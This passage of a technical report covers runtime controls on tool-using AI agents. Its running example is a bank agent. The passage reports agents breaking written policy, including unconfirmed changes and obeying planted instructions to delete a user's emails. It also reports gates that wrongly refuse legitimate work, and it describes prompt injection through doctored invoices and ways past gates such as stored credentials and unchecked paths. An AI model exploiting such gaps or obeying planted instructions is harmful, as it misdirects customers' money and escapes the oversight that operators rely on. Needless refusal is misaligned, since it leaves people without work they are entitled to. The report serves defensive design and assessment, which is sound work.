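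Finally, a reviewer can approve each payment. If the screen shows only "Printer, 4,800 dollars", she will probably approve it. If it also shows that the customer has never paid this account and that earlier invoices went to account 7731, she may call the printer, which none of the software layers would do. An auditor can check who approved the payment, when, and what the screen displayed. The software must also hold the payment until the reviewer decides. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks that offer approval before execution and found that none reliably held back every action awaiting approval.

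The bank's agent had another way to pay, because it could run programs on a machine that stored a password for the payment system. The same limits do much worse against a payment made that way:

| Where the limit sits | Payment to 9046 through `pay` | Same payment through a program with the stored password |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | May stop it | May stop it |
| Training | May stop it | May stop it |
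| Second model | May stop it | May stop it, if it also judges programs |
| Gate on `pay` | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Agent's credentials | A drafts-only token stops it; a general payment token does not | Do not stop it, because the program uses another credential |
| Receiving system | A payee list stops it; a 5,000-dollar cap does not | Same result, if the limits apply to every login |
| Human approval | Depends on what the reviewer sees | Does not stop it, because no request reaches the reviewer |

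### Showing that every action passes the gate

The right-hand column is a failure of complete mediation. To prevent this, a firm has to start from the effect it wants to control and find every way to produce it. For the bank, the effect is money leaving a customer's account. If the bank starts from the agent's list of tools instead, it will find `pay` and miss the stored password. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design in which each protected action needs a signed permit, includes a test of such a bypass. When its developers opened one direct path around the permit check, the action went ahead even though every check on the normal path was working.

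An assessor should ask for the full list of paths and the check on each. *Governed MCP* (2026), for example, describes a system that checks tool calls in the core of the operating system. An early version of the paper claimed 123 paths, all of them covered. The author withdrew that claim after a new test found 59 paths, of which 43 had a check. The corrected count is less impressive, but it shows an assessor that 16 paths still need an explanation.

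For an agent like the bank's, these conditions need to hold, and an assessor can check most of them from configuration:

- The agent has no general-purpose shell or browser, meaning a tool that can run any command or visit any site. The assessor reads the tool list from the live system, including tools built into the agent product. Shi and colleagues warn that Progent, their gate, can't cover built-in tools when a firm installs it as a proxy between the agent and its external tools. If the agent has to run programs, the network settings should prevent that machine from reaching the payment system.
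- No second credential is within the agent's reach. The assessor gets a list, from the payment system itself, of every identity that can create a payment, and finds out who or what holds each one. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a vault that keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them, which leaves no password on the agent's machine.
- Sub-agents have the same limits. An agent may pass part of a task to another agent, and *CAPMAS* (2026) notes that a common type of token hands each of them the user's full authority. Its own tokens allow an agent to narrow the permissions it passes on but never to widen them. The assessor compares each sub-agent's tools and token with the main agent's, and checks that they share one allowance. Two sub-agents with separate limits of 5,000 dollars can spend 10,000.
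- Tool definitions can't change unnoticed. A definition gives a tool's name, purpose and arguments, and the gate's rules rely on those names. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, also list hidden instructions in tool descriptions among the threats to agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a scheme in which suppliers sign each version of a definition. The assessor compares the live version with the approved one and checks that a mismatch disables the tool. A valid signature shows who issued the definition, but not that the tool behaves as described.
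- The gate refuses calls when it breaks down. Reddy and colleagues' gates let a call through if the gate itself crashes, so that bugs don't cause false blocks. That may suit a study of how many tasks an agent completes, but in a bank it would mean that a software error removes the payment limit.
- The agent can't edit the rules or alter a call after the check. The assessor looks at who has write access to the rule files. For the call itself, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, compute a digital fingerprint of the approved call, compute it again just before execution, and refuse the call if the two differ.

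If an agent needs a shell to do its work, the firm can add checks in the operating system, which controls whether programs can open files or make network connections. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that enforcement at this level detected 77.2% of rule violations in its tests, against 34–40% for three kinds of check on tool calls. But the operating system has less information about what an action means. For example, it may detect an encrypted connection to the payment system but not the payee or the amount. *AgentBouncer* (2026) also works at this level, but it sends requests that its preset profile doesn't cover to a language model, so an auditor should assess those decisions as the output of a second model, not of a gate.

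Inspecting the configuration shows only how the system was set up that day. A bank could add a password the next morning, so there is reason to keep comparing the gate's log with the payments ledger, as the clinic did with its renewals.

### Permission from the request or from the policy

A gate that covers every path still needs a rule for which payments to allow. The rule can come from the customer's request or the bank's written policy, and the choice matters most when the request doesn't name the payee.

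Progent takes it from the request. Before the agent has read any outside documents, a language model turns the request into rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. Software then checks every call against the rules. It applies prohibitions before permissions, and blocks any call that matches no rule. As the agent learns more, the model may propose a new policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy, a program called a solver checks whether

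A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, the change takes effect automatically. If it would allow even one extra call, it needs approval, as 6% of the updates did in Shi and colleagues' tests. Approval is necessary because hostile text in a tool result may lead the model to relax the rules, a danger that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out.

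An assessor should look first at who gives that approval. Progent has a setting that approves every expansion automatically, and when it is on, the solver's check doesn't prevent any expansion. The firm can also add fixed rules, which take priority over those for the task. A fixed prohibition therefore applies whatever the customer asks for, but a broad fixed rule allowing `pay` would also override any narrower rule that the model had derived from the request.

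If the customer writes "pay 4,800 dollars to account 7731", Progent can allow only that payment. But if the customer writes "settle the March bill from the printer", the request contains no account number, so the rules must either allow any payee or take the payee from a document, which the attacker has altered. Yu and colleagues ran Progent with automatically written rules on a simulated bank, and all sixteen attacks that still succeeded involved four tasks of this kind, such as paying a bill "like last month". Their own gate refused every payment to the attacker in those tasks because its rule about known payees came from the bank's policy and applied however the customer phrased the request.

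Yu and colleagues compared their own system with a competitor, Progent, and didn't test Progent with handwritten rules. A bank could list known payees in Progent's fixed rules and should get much the same protection. The result is therefore better evidence about where rules should come from than about which software to buy.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, deals with the missing payee by tracking where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model reads the trusted request and writes a short program to open the invoice, extract the account and amount, and make the payment. A second model, which has no tools, extracts those values from the invoice. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the bank's rules to these labels.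 The line planted in the invoice can't add a step to the program, but it can change the account number that the second model extracts.

One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules forbids payments whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. It would stop the payment to 9046, but also the genuine payment to 7731, because the $4,800 amount comes from the same invoice. The bank would have to either accept amounts from invoices and rely on a cap, or ask the customer to confirm each amount.

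CaMeL also checks each call separately as it arises. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before any of it runs, so it can reject a plan that lacks a required approval. Both require an agent that writes its plan as a program, whereas a firm can fit Progent to most existing agents. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL's restricted form of Python makes it difficult to prove in advance where information will flow.

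Rules based on the bank's policy can allow a payment the customer didn't ask for, which rules based on the customer's request can block. Suppose the customer asks the agent to pay the printer, but the agent picks the account of a courier the customer also uses. The courier is a known payee, so the policy's rule allows the payment. Ameur and colleagues call such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized", since it comes from a reliable source but isn't the one the user meant. Their system allows a recipient only if the user's request authorises it and its source is acceptable. This requires a hand-maintained directory that translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses.

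Without the directory, a gate could require the payee's details to appear word for word in the request. In Ameur and colleagues' tests, a check like this blocked all 50 wrong values but also blocked 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. Their own system also blocked all 50 wrong values and allowed every legitimate task, but they had given it the correct interpretation of each request. A bank's gate would have to get that interpretation from a model, which may misinterpret the request.

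## Turning a written policy into rules that software can check

Banks write their policies for people, but a gate can only apply rules whose conditions software can evaluate. Reddy and colleagues treat a policy rule as enforceable by their gates if software can check it from the arguments of the call and the current state of the database. "Never pay more than 5,000 dollars" meets this requirement, but "Treat customers fairly" doesn't.

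### What software can check

Kekatos and colleagues divide agent policies into four classes, according to what the software has to examine. The examples here are invented for the bank's invoice agent and the clinic's renewal agent:

| Class | Bank | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Block any payment above 5,000 dollars | Block any renewal of a drug that isn't on the approved list |
| Earlier data in the trace | Pay only accounts that the customer named or that appear in the transaction history | Renew only at the dose shown in the patient's record |
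| Elapsed time | Treat a customer's approval as expired after 24 hours | Renew metformin only if the patient has had a kidney test in the past year |
| Meaning of free text | Never mislead a customer about whether a payment is refundable | Never advise a patient to change a dose |

Rules about elapsed time need reliable timestamps as well as a record of earlier events. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' examples, an agent may export data only if the person consented within the previous 24 hours. Their monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent, raised an alarm for the same export at 48 hours, and accepted it again after the person renewed consent. They had to write the logs for this example themselves because none of the three public collections of agent runs they studied records real times.

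Structural checking can't cover the last class, because it compares names, values, order and times. A message to a patient is one block of text, and the agent can word the same bad advice in many ways. A filter that blocks the word "double" would miss "take another one at bedtime" and stop "do not double your dose".

Kekatos and colleagues measured this limit on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. Their general rules about risky actions flagged only 71 of the 301 unsafe records and wrongly flagged 44 of the 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, which don't produce a distinctive pattern of tool calls.

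A firm can sometimes rewrite a rule about what text means as a rule about a tool call. The clinic could allow dosage information to reach patients only through a tool that copies it from the prescription, and the gate could check that tool's arguments. But the agent could still put advice in an ordinary chat message, so the clinic would need another way to check those messages. FORGE, the monitor described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, lets a rule use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The gate then applies the classifier's answer exactly, even when it is wrong.

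### From a sentence to a rule

NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' system, offers the most detailed record of how a policy becomes rules and what goes wrong on the way. It works in four steps, only one of which uses a language model:

1. Parse: a program splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each one came from.
2. Extract: a language model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It must pick the condition from a list that people wrote beforehand, with 34 entries for three customer-service domains. The model does this five times, and NOMOS later discards rules that only a minority of the attempts produced.
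3. Resolve: a program compares each candidate with the definitions of the agent's tools, then repairs or rejects those that couldn't work.
4. Materialise: a program writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of every repair and rejection.

An airline's policy, for example, contained the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The model chose the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool `update_reservation_flights`. The resolve step confirmed that both exist and that the tool takes a reservation number, which the condition needs to look up the cabin.

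This rule is a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition holds. NOMOS also writes preconditions, which block a call until their condition holds. If the gate's store contains nothing about the cabin, the prohibition lets the change through, whereas a precondition that requires the customer's confirmation blocks the change if the store has no record of that confirmation. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for approvals, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

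Yu and colleagues compiled an airline's policy and a retailer's, and counted the candidates that couldn't work as written:

| Defect | Airline, of 79 candidates | Retailer, of 53 candidates | Effect if enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers "all tools" and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 | Blocks unrelated work |
| Reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 | Blocks the tool permanently |
| Demands confirmation for read-only lookups | 5 | 0 | The customer must approve a flight-status check |
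| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | Blocks the tool permanently |
| Blocks the tools that satisfy the condition | 0 | 4 | No conversation can proceed |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) | |

The candidates come from all five attempts, so the same mistake can count several times. After NOMOS merged duplicates and dropped the minority candidates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Yu and colleagues also drew a fresh set of candidates and switched off every check to see which rules would have gone into service. In that set, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never work.

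None of the candidate rules in the two main compilations referred to a nonexistent tool. The bad rules looked plausible, so someone skimming the list could easily approve them. A more powerful commercial model also made such mistakes. Six of its 91 candidates relied on an argument the tool lacked, and one of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer was authenticated, even though the airline's agent had no authentication tool.

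These figures come from a company that has not released its compiler, so outsiders can't rerun the extraction. But Yu and colleagues published the compilation reports and the rules they enforced, so readers can check individual rules against the policies.

### The rule that blocked its own solution

The retailer's policy told the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation, by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. From this, the model extracted a candidate that amounts to:

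`block every tool when user_not_authenticated`

Suppose a gate blocks every tool call until the customer is authenticated, and a customer writes in to cancel an order. The agent asks for her email address and calls `find_user_id_by_email`, but the gate blocks the call because she isn't authenticated yet. It blocks `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, the only other way to authenticate her, for the same reason. Every later call fails too. A new employee would understand that the rule can't apply to the identity check itself, but the gate applies it as written.

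NOMOS repairs this with a subtraction. Let T be the set of tools that the rule blocks and E the set of tools that can satisfy its condition. The repaired rule blocks only

T \ E

which means the tools in T that are not in E. The two lookup tools drop out, and the tools for cancelling, changing and returning orders remain blocked until one of the lookups succeeds. The program doesn't have to understand authentication, but it does need a correct list of the tools that provide it, which a person prepares in advance.

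The check examines one rule at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules. For example, a bank might block the identity check until the customer has accepted the terms of service, and block the tool that records acceptance until the customer's identity has been checked. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they prevent both steps. Yu and colleagues wrote two rules that deadlocked each other, and NOMOS loaded them without reporting a problem.

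### Replaying rules over old conversations

The resolve step doesn't check rules against the policy text, so a rule can pass every check and still have the wrong meaning. The telephone company's backwards rule about overdue bills passed because its tools existed, its arguments matched and its condition could be satisfied.

Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent had worked without a gate. They kept only the runs that the benchmark had scored as successful. A program went through each conversation in order, updated the store of facts as a live gate would, and noted which calls the rules would have refused. If a rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool in these runs, NOMOS flags the link between the two.

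NOMOS flagged the overdue-bill rule because it refused nearly every payment request. But the same rule also guarded a tool for restoring a customer's phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a sensible protection from that tool, so the right repair was to detach the rule from the payment-request tool only.

The 90% threshold is unsuitable for a bank because it would pass a rule that blocks half of all legitimate payments. In the tests, the airline's confirmation rule blocked 5 of 6 bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes in successful runs without raising a flag. Most of these blocks happened because the agent made two changes after a single "yes" from the customer, and the rule required a "yes" for each. Whether they were false blocks depends on how one reads the policy.

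Replay has other limits. A successful run can contain an improper call that the scoring missed, so refusing a recorded call isn't always a mistake. A live agent might respond to a refusal by asking the customer to confirm and then carrying on, but a recorded agent can't react. Replay also can't test the rules on a tool that no recorded run used, such as the airline's tool for issuing travel certificates.

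Replaying successful runs can reveal rules that block too much but not rules that block too little, because a rule that never blocks anything would pass every time. To find weak rules, a bank could also replay payments it knows to be bad, such as past frauds, and check that the rules block them.

### Stronger guarantees and what they cost

NOMOS compares lists of names to check whether a rule can work. Other systems offer stronger guarantees about the rules or the code that applies them, but they take more work.

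Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write two things from a security request: a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, and a contract for that function. The contract consists of preconditions, which must be true before the function runs, and postconditions, which must be true afterwards. Logicians write such a claim as

{P} program {Q}

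meaning that if P holds at the start, Q holds at the end. A program called Nagini tries to prove the claim for every possible input. If it fails, it returns an error or a counterexample, and the language model revises the function or the contract. Before this, the system questions the user about ambiguities in the request and runs generated tests, which are cheaper than a proof.

In one test based on intensive care, an agent answered questions using ten patient databases, and each type of staff member could see only certain databases and categories of information. VeriGuard made the right decision on every request with all three models tested, while hard-coded rules from earlier work were right 81% of the time. In a test on web tasks, VeriGuard caught at least 99% of forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked should have been allowed.

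The proofs' contribution is unclear. In a test on a separate set of attacks, Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of their system one by one, and successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. The experiment therefore couldn't show any further benefit from verification, although a proof might still exclude errors that those attacks didn't trigger.

Formally verifying an agent's functions requires a formal contract for every policy, and the verifier can't express some complex properties. The method is also vulnerable at run time, because a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the verified function's arguments. Suppose a bank has a proven function that allows a payment only if `payee_known` is true. If the model reads a doctored invoice and reports `payee_known=True`, the function behaves as proven but still allows the payment to the attacker.

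FORGE uses Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. A rule in Datalog has a conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This blocks action a if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted material has influenced it, and it depends on sensitive data. Further rules spread these labels from one event to the next:

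`Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').`

If event e depends on a tainted event e′, e is tainted too. So if the clinic's agent copies patient data into a summary and then quotes the summary in an email, the rule still applies to the email.

Datalog always produces an answer from a finite set of facts, which matters for a gate that must allow or block a payment before it is sent. Engineers can also analyse the rules before using them, for example to find contradictions or the conditions under which the gate would allow a given action. In the customer-service tests, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

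FORGE's main drawback is the record-keeping it requires. It needs a graph of which messages, tool calls and results may have influenced which others, and its software must be connected to every place where an agent produces or uses information. An extra link in the graph may cause FORGE to block a legitimate action, while a missing link can hide the influence of a planted instruction. In the tests of information leaks, tasks took between 35% and 104% longer, partly because blocked agents went back to the model for another attempt.

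Yu and colleagues describe three more approaches, which they compared on paper without running them:

- Cedar is a language for writing permissions, and Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have a language model translate agent instructions into it. Cedar's own analysis program then looks for rules that conflict or have no effect, and the model revises them. They measured how much of the original instructions the rules covered by replaying recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a set of medical tasks. A firm that adopts this approach has to maintain Cedar and its analysis tools as well as the agent.
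- Winston, Winston and Just (2026) turn policies into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. This would suit a rule such as "today's payments plus this one must not exceed 20,000 dollars". The solver runs at every call, and people still have to guide the translation.
- Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) generate a piece of guard code for each tool. A language model writes examples of calls that comply with the policy and calls that violate it, software turns these into tests, and the model rewrites the code until it passes. This costs extra model calls during preparation, and passing the tests says nothing about cases they leave out. The team also scored its code on 61 hand-written tests.

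If the model that generates the tests misreads the policy in the same way as the model that wrote the code, the code will pass. A proof has a similar weakness when one model writes both the function and its contract.

### What a proof about a payment rule establishes

In the time-based logic that Kekatos and colleagues use, the bank's rule about known payees and its 5,000-dollar limit become:

□ ∀p ∀x ( pay(p, x) → ( ⧫ named(p) ∨ ⧫ history(p) ) ∧ x ≤ 5000 )

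Here p is an account and x is an amount in dollars. The arrow means "only if", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that at every moment, for every account and amount, the agent pays x to p only if x is at most 5,000 and either the customer named p earlier or p appeared earlier in the history.

A proof about the gate establishes something narrower. Let F be the store of facts at the moment of the call. The theorem would be that, for every p, x and F:

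if gate(pay(p, x), F) = allow, then ( named(p) ∈ F or history(p) ∈ F ) and x ≤ 5000

The symbol ∈ means "is in". The proof covers every account and amount, including ones no tester thought of, so no bug in the proven code can let the gate approve a payment of 5,001 dollars or a payment to an account missing from the store.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* sets out two conditions for FORGE, complete mediation and accurate facts for the monitor. The bank needs both to conclude from this theorem that the agent follows the rule, because the theorem doesn't include them. If a faulty database lookup puts `history("9046")` in the store, the gate will approve the payment to account 9046 and the theorem will still be true.

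Accuracy also depends on what the conditions mean. In one of Yu and colleagues' office tests, an agent deleted files 1 and 2 on an attacker's orders because the gate treated any identifier in the user's message as one the user had named. The user had typed those numbers only to number a list. The term "transaction history" is also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker might send the customer a small unsolicited payment and so appear in the history as a known party. If the bank meant "people this customer has paid before", `history` should include only outgoing payments, but a proof about the gate cannot establish which meaning the bank intended.

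A gate that refused every payment would satisfy the theorem. To exclude false blocks, the bank would also need to prove the converse, that the gate allows a payment whenever the payee is in the store and the amount is within the limit. Neither theorem would limit the total paid over several calls.

### Whether the formal rule matches the policy

People translate the law into a written policy, the policy into formal rules, and the rules into the code that the gate runs. A proof covers only the last of these translations. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of their verification depends on users checking by hand that the generated constraints reflect what they intended, and the FORGE paper says that its translation from ordinary language has no formal guarantee.

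NOMOS produced several rules that passed every structural check but did not match the policy. The basic-economy rule blocked passengers who wanted to upgrade their cabin and keep their flights, which another clause of the policy allows. In a test on travel bookings, the policy let the agent create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change. It allowed an attacker's event because the user had asked for an email.

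Sometimes the policy itself is ambiguous. The airline required explicit confirmation before any change to a booking, but didn't make clear whether one "yes" could cover several changes announced together. The agent without a gate broke the policy in 66.3% of its state-changing calls if each change needs its own confirmation, and in 36.8% if one confirmation can cover the batch. A better translator couldn't settle this, because only the airline can decide what it meant.

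As a safeguard, experts can review the rules. This is practical for ten rules, each listed with its original policy sentence, but much less so for several hundred lines of code. Reviewers can also misread the policy in the same way as the translator. Yu and colleagues' separate, hand-written set of rules for measuring violations contained the same overly broad basic-economy rule, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal the error. They found it by examining individual refusals.

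Experts also notice wrong rules more easily than missing ones. The hand-written rules for the retailer at first lacked two requirements, one about which card may receive a refund and one about exchanging an item for itself. When Yu and colleagues added them, the measured violation rate under the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behavior had not changed. The first rate was too low because the gate and the tool that measured violations had both left out the same requirements.

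A language model can also serve as a reviewer, with similar caution. Yu and colleagues asked one to judge 159 calls against the clauses their hand-written rules were meant to encode, and it disagreed with the rules on 77. By their analysis, the model had the facts wrong in 30 of these cases, the rules had missed a violation in 3, 43 were disagreements about interpretation, and one remained unresolved. The disagreements about interpretation may be the most useful to a bank, since they show which sentences its compliance staff should rewrite.

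Another safeguard is an entailment check, which tests whether one statement follows from another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes checks in both directions between the policy and the formal rules. Coverage means every relevant requirement in the policy has at least one formal rule, which helps catch omissions. Faithfulness means the policy justifies every formal rule, which helps catch invented rules. But whoever performs the check still has to interpret the policy sentence, so the comparison can't be as certain as a proof about two formulas.

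A rule can also cover less than the policy requires. The retailer's policy required confirmation before any action that updates the database. NOMOS produced a confirmation rule, so a simple coverage check would count that sentence as covered. But the rule didn't apply to the tool for changing a customer's home address, and the agent changed addresses without confirmation. A coverage check should therefore check each sentence against every tool. It should also account for every section, since NOMOS extracted candidates from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retailer's 12. Some of the other sections may contain nothing a gate could enforce, but somebody has to confirm that.

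Compliance staff can help without reading any logic, by approving examples. The bank would show them specific payments, ask whether the policy allows each one, and check that the gate gives the same answers. Useful examples would include a payment of exactly 5,000 dollars and a payment to a company that has sent the customer money but never received any. At the airline, one example of a passenger upgrading a basic-economy seat would have exposed the bad rule. Zwerdling and colleagues did similar testing, but a language model wrote the examples from which their system generated its tests, so nobody with authority over the policy had decided the answers.

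Choosing the examples is difficult because staff can approve only the cases they are shown. One way to find informative examples would be to have two engineers formalise the same sentence independently, then use a solver to search for a payment that one version allows and the other blocks. Compliance staff would then only have to decide whether to allow that payment. This method would miss a mistake that both engineers made, because their versions would agree.

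None of these methods checks the policy against the law. NOMOS, FORGE and VeriGuard all start from the firm's own instructions, so they compile an unlawful policy just as they would a lawful one. Suppose a state required a patient to have seen a prescriber within the past year before any renewal, and the clinic's policy left this out. Even if the rules matched the policy exactly and the code matched the rules, the agent would still renew prescriptions unlawfully. A lawyer would have to read the policy to find the omission, and reread it whenever the law changed.

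## Whether restricted agents comply in tests

Recorded conversations can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, so researchers also run live agents in simulated businesses, with and without a restriction, and compare the results. Several groups have used the public benchmarks τ²-bench and AgentDojo, neither of which counts policy violations directly.

### How the benchmarks keep score

τ²-bench supplied the simulated airline, retailer and telephone company in the earlier examples. In each task, the agent has a written policy, tools for looking things up and tools for changing the company's database, while a second language model plays the customer. At the end, software compares the database with the correct final state, and the benchmark also checks statements about what should have happened in the conversation. In some tasks the right outcome is a refusal. Kang and colleagues count 24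 such tasks among the airline's 50, 7 among the retailer's 114 and 43 among the telephone company's 114.

An agent can pass a task and still break the policy, for example by making the right change without asking the customer to confirm it. Yu and colleagues counted violations by running separate checking rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, over the recorded conversations. They found violations in 52 of the 239 retail conversations where an agent without a gate had passed the task.

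Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so researchers repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in c of its n attempts at a task, its score for k attempts in a row is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This estimates the chance that k attempts would all succeed, and the benchmark averages it over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts scores 0.8 for one attempt, 6/10 = 0.6 for two and 0 for five. A bank that pays the same printer every month should care more about the scores for several attempts.

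AgentDojo tests resistance to prompt injection. It pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal, and plants the attacker's instructions in material the agent will read. The banking suite has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. AgentDojo also records whether the agent completed the user's task, with and without an attack.

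The benchmark has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each suite. Their first banking policy required a separate confirmation from the customer, which interfered with legitimate tasks, so they revised it using the ordinary runs but not the attacked ones. Their figure for refused work in banking may therefore be somewhat too low.

AgentDojo can overcount or undercount successful attacks. In a suite set in Slack, it recorded 11 successful attacks on one gated agent although the gate had blocked every malicious call, because the scorer for that goal checks the calls the agent attempted, including blocked ones. In a suite of office tasks, it recorded nine attacks on the same agent as failures because no information reached the attacker, although in those runs the agent had followed the attacker's instructions to delete the user's emails or files, including 37 emails.

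### Violations with and without a gate

For τ²-bench, Yu and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, and gave it five attempts at each airline task and four at each retail task. They ran every conversation once without a gate and once with the rules that their compiler had produced:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 250 | 250 | 456 | 456 |
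| State-changing calls that went through | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Calls the gate refused | – | 226 | – | 208 |
| Tasks passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks passed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline's violation rate has a different denominator in each column, because the gated agent made only a third as many changes. Over the same number of conversations, violations fell from 234 to 3, a factor of 78, while the rate fell by a factor of 26. The rate therefore understates how well the gate prevented violations. But it also doesn't show how much less the agent did, and a gate that refused every call would have had no violations. At the retailer, the agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, so inactivity can't explain the reduction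 there.

The share of tasks passed should fall when an agent stops working, but the airline test is a poor check for this because almost half of its tasks call for a refusal. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the same ten rules. Violations fell from 359 of 413 calls to 2 of 28, and the share of tasks passed rose from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 conversations). Because the agent made only 28 database changes in total, at least 89 of the 117 successes involved no change to the database, and a bank agent that behaved this way would commit few violations but leave many invoices unpaid.

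The violation rate also covers only the clauses that Yu and colleagues could encode as checking rules. For instance, the retailer's policy tells the agent to list the details of a change before the customer says yes. The rules check only for the "yes", because the researchers couldn't write a software check for the listing. They also asked a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare a sample of calls with the full policies. It flagged 14 of the 100 sampled calls that had passed the rules, for reasons such as a price that the agent hadn't recalculated. The model made many factual mistakes in this comparison, so some of the 14 objections may be wrong. Still, the airline's 2.6% covers only 16 clauses, and the rate for the whole policy is probably higher.

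### Refusals that help and refusals that don't

Reddy and colleagues found that gates helped an agent complete more tasks at the simulated airline. They tested four hand-written gates with GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model. The agent passed 74 of 250 attempts without gates and 105 of 250 with them. When they repeated the experiment with 750 new attempts for each version, the agent passed 231 without gates and 323 with them. The share of tasks that the agent would pass five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%.

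The airline's permissive tools explain most of this. A forbidden change usually leaves the database wrong, which fails the task. If a gate refuses the change, the agent has another chance. The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something, where the pass rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

At the retailer, many of the tools already reject forbidden changes, and adding a set of gates did not improve the agent's results. The agent passed 40 of 64 attempts without the gates and 37 with them. The drop was partly due to a programming error that made one gate block corrected retries.

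Reddy and colleagues also checked each refusal against the benchmark's own solution to the task. If the solution makes the call that the gate refused, they counted a false block. These are their results for the four gates and a fifth that they tried but left out of the final set:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
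| Charge correctly for baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Leave basic-economy bookings alone | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Keep the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Altogether, 63 of 320 refusals were false blocks, or about one in five. Most of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. Task success fell when Reddy and colleagues removed it from the set of five, but rose slightly when they removed any other gate, even the passenger gate, which never blocked a legitimate call. A correct refusal can still lead to a failed task if the agent doesn't know what to do next. In one airline task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts.

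Results also depend on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues chose because this kind of failure was common in them, the gates raised success by 30 points, compared with 12.4 points on the full set. A bank that receives a supplier's test results should therefore ask who chose the tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tested their gates on the same tasks they wrote them for. Each refusal came with a reason, so part of the gain may come from reminding the agent of the rule.

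### Stronger models

More capable models break the rules less often, but they still break them. When Reddy and colleagues ran their four gates with GPT-5.2, passes rose from 153 to 179 of 250 attempts. They haven't repeated this test, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, so the true effect may be tiny. A gate refused at least one call in 43 of the 250 gated attempts. Some of these refusals may have been mistaken, since results on a few tasks were worse with the gates on.

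Kang and colleagues tested GPT 5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, on all three τ²-bench businesses. They scored tasks that call for a refusal separately from tasks that call for a permitted change. At the airline, with no outside check, the agent handled 75.0% of the refusal tasks correctly in all four attempts, but only 19.2% of the permitted-change tasks.

Kang and colleagues then added ToolGuard, the guard code that Zwerdling and colleagues generate from a policy. In single attempts, correct refusals rose from 86.5% to 96.9%, but correctly completed changes fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. This is a larger loss of legitimate work than Reddy and colleagues or Yu and colleagues found at the same airline. The overall pass rate fell only from 64.0% to 57.5%, so on its own it would have hidden most of that loss. Firms should ask for separate results on tasks that call for a refusal and tasks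 that call for a change.

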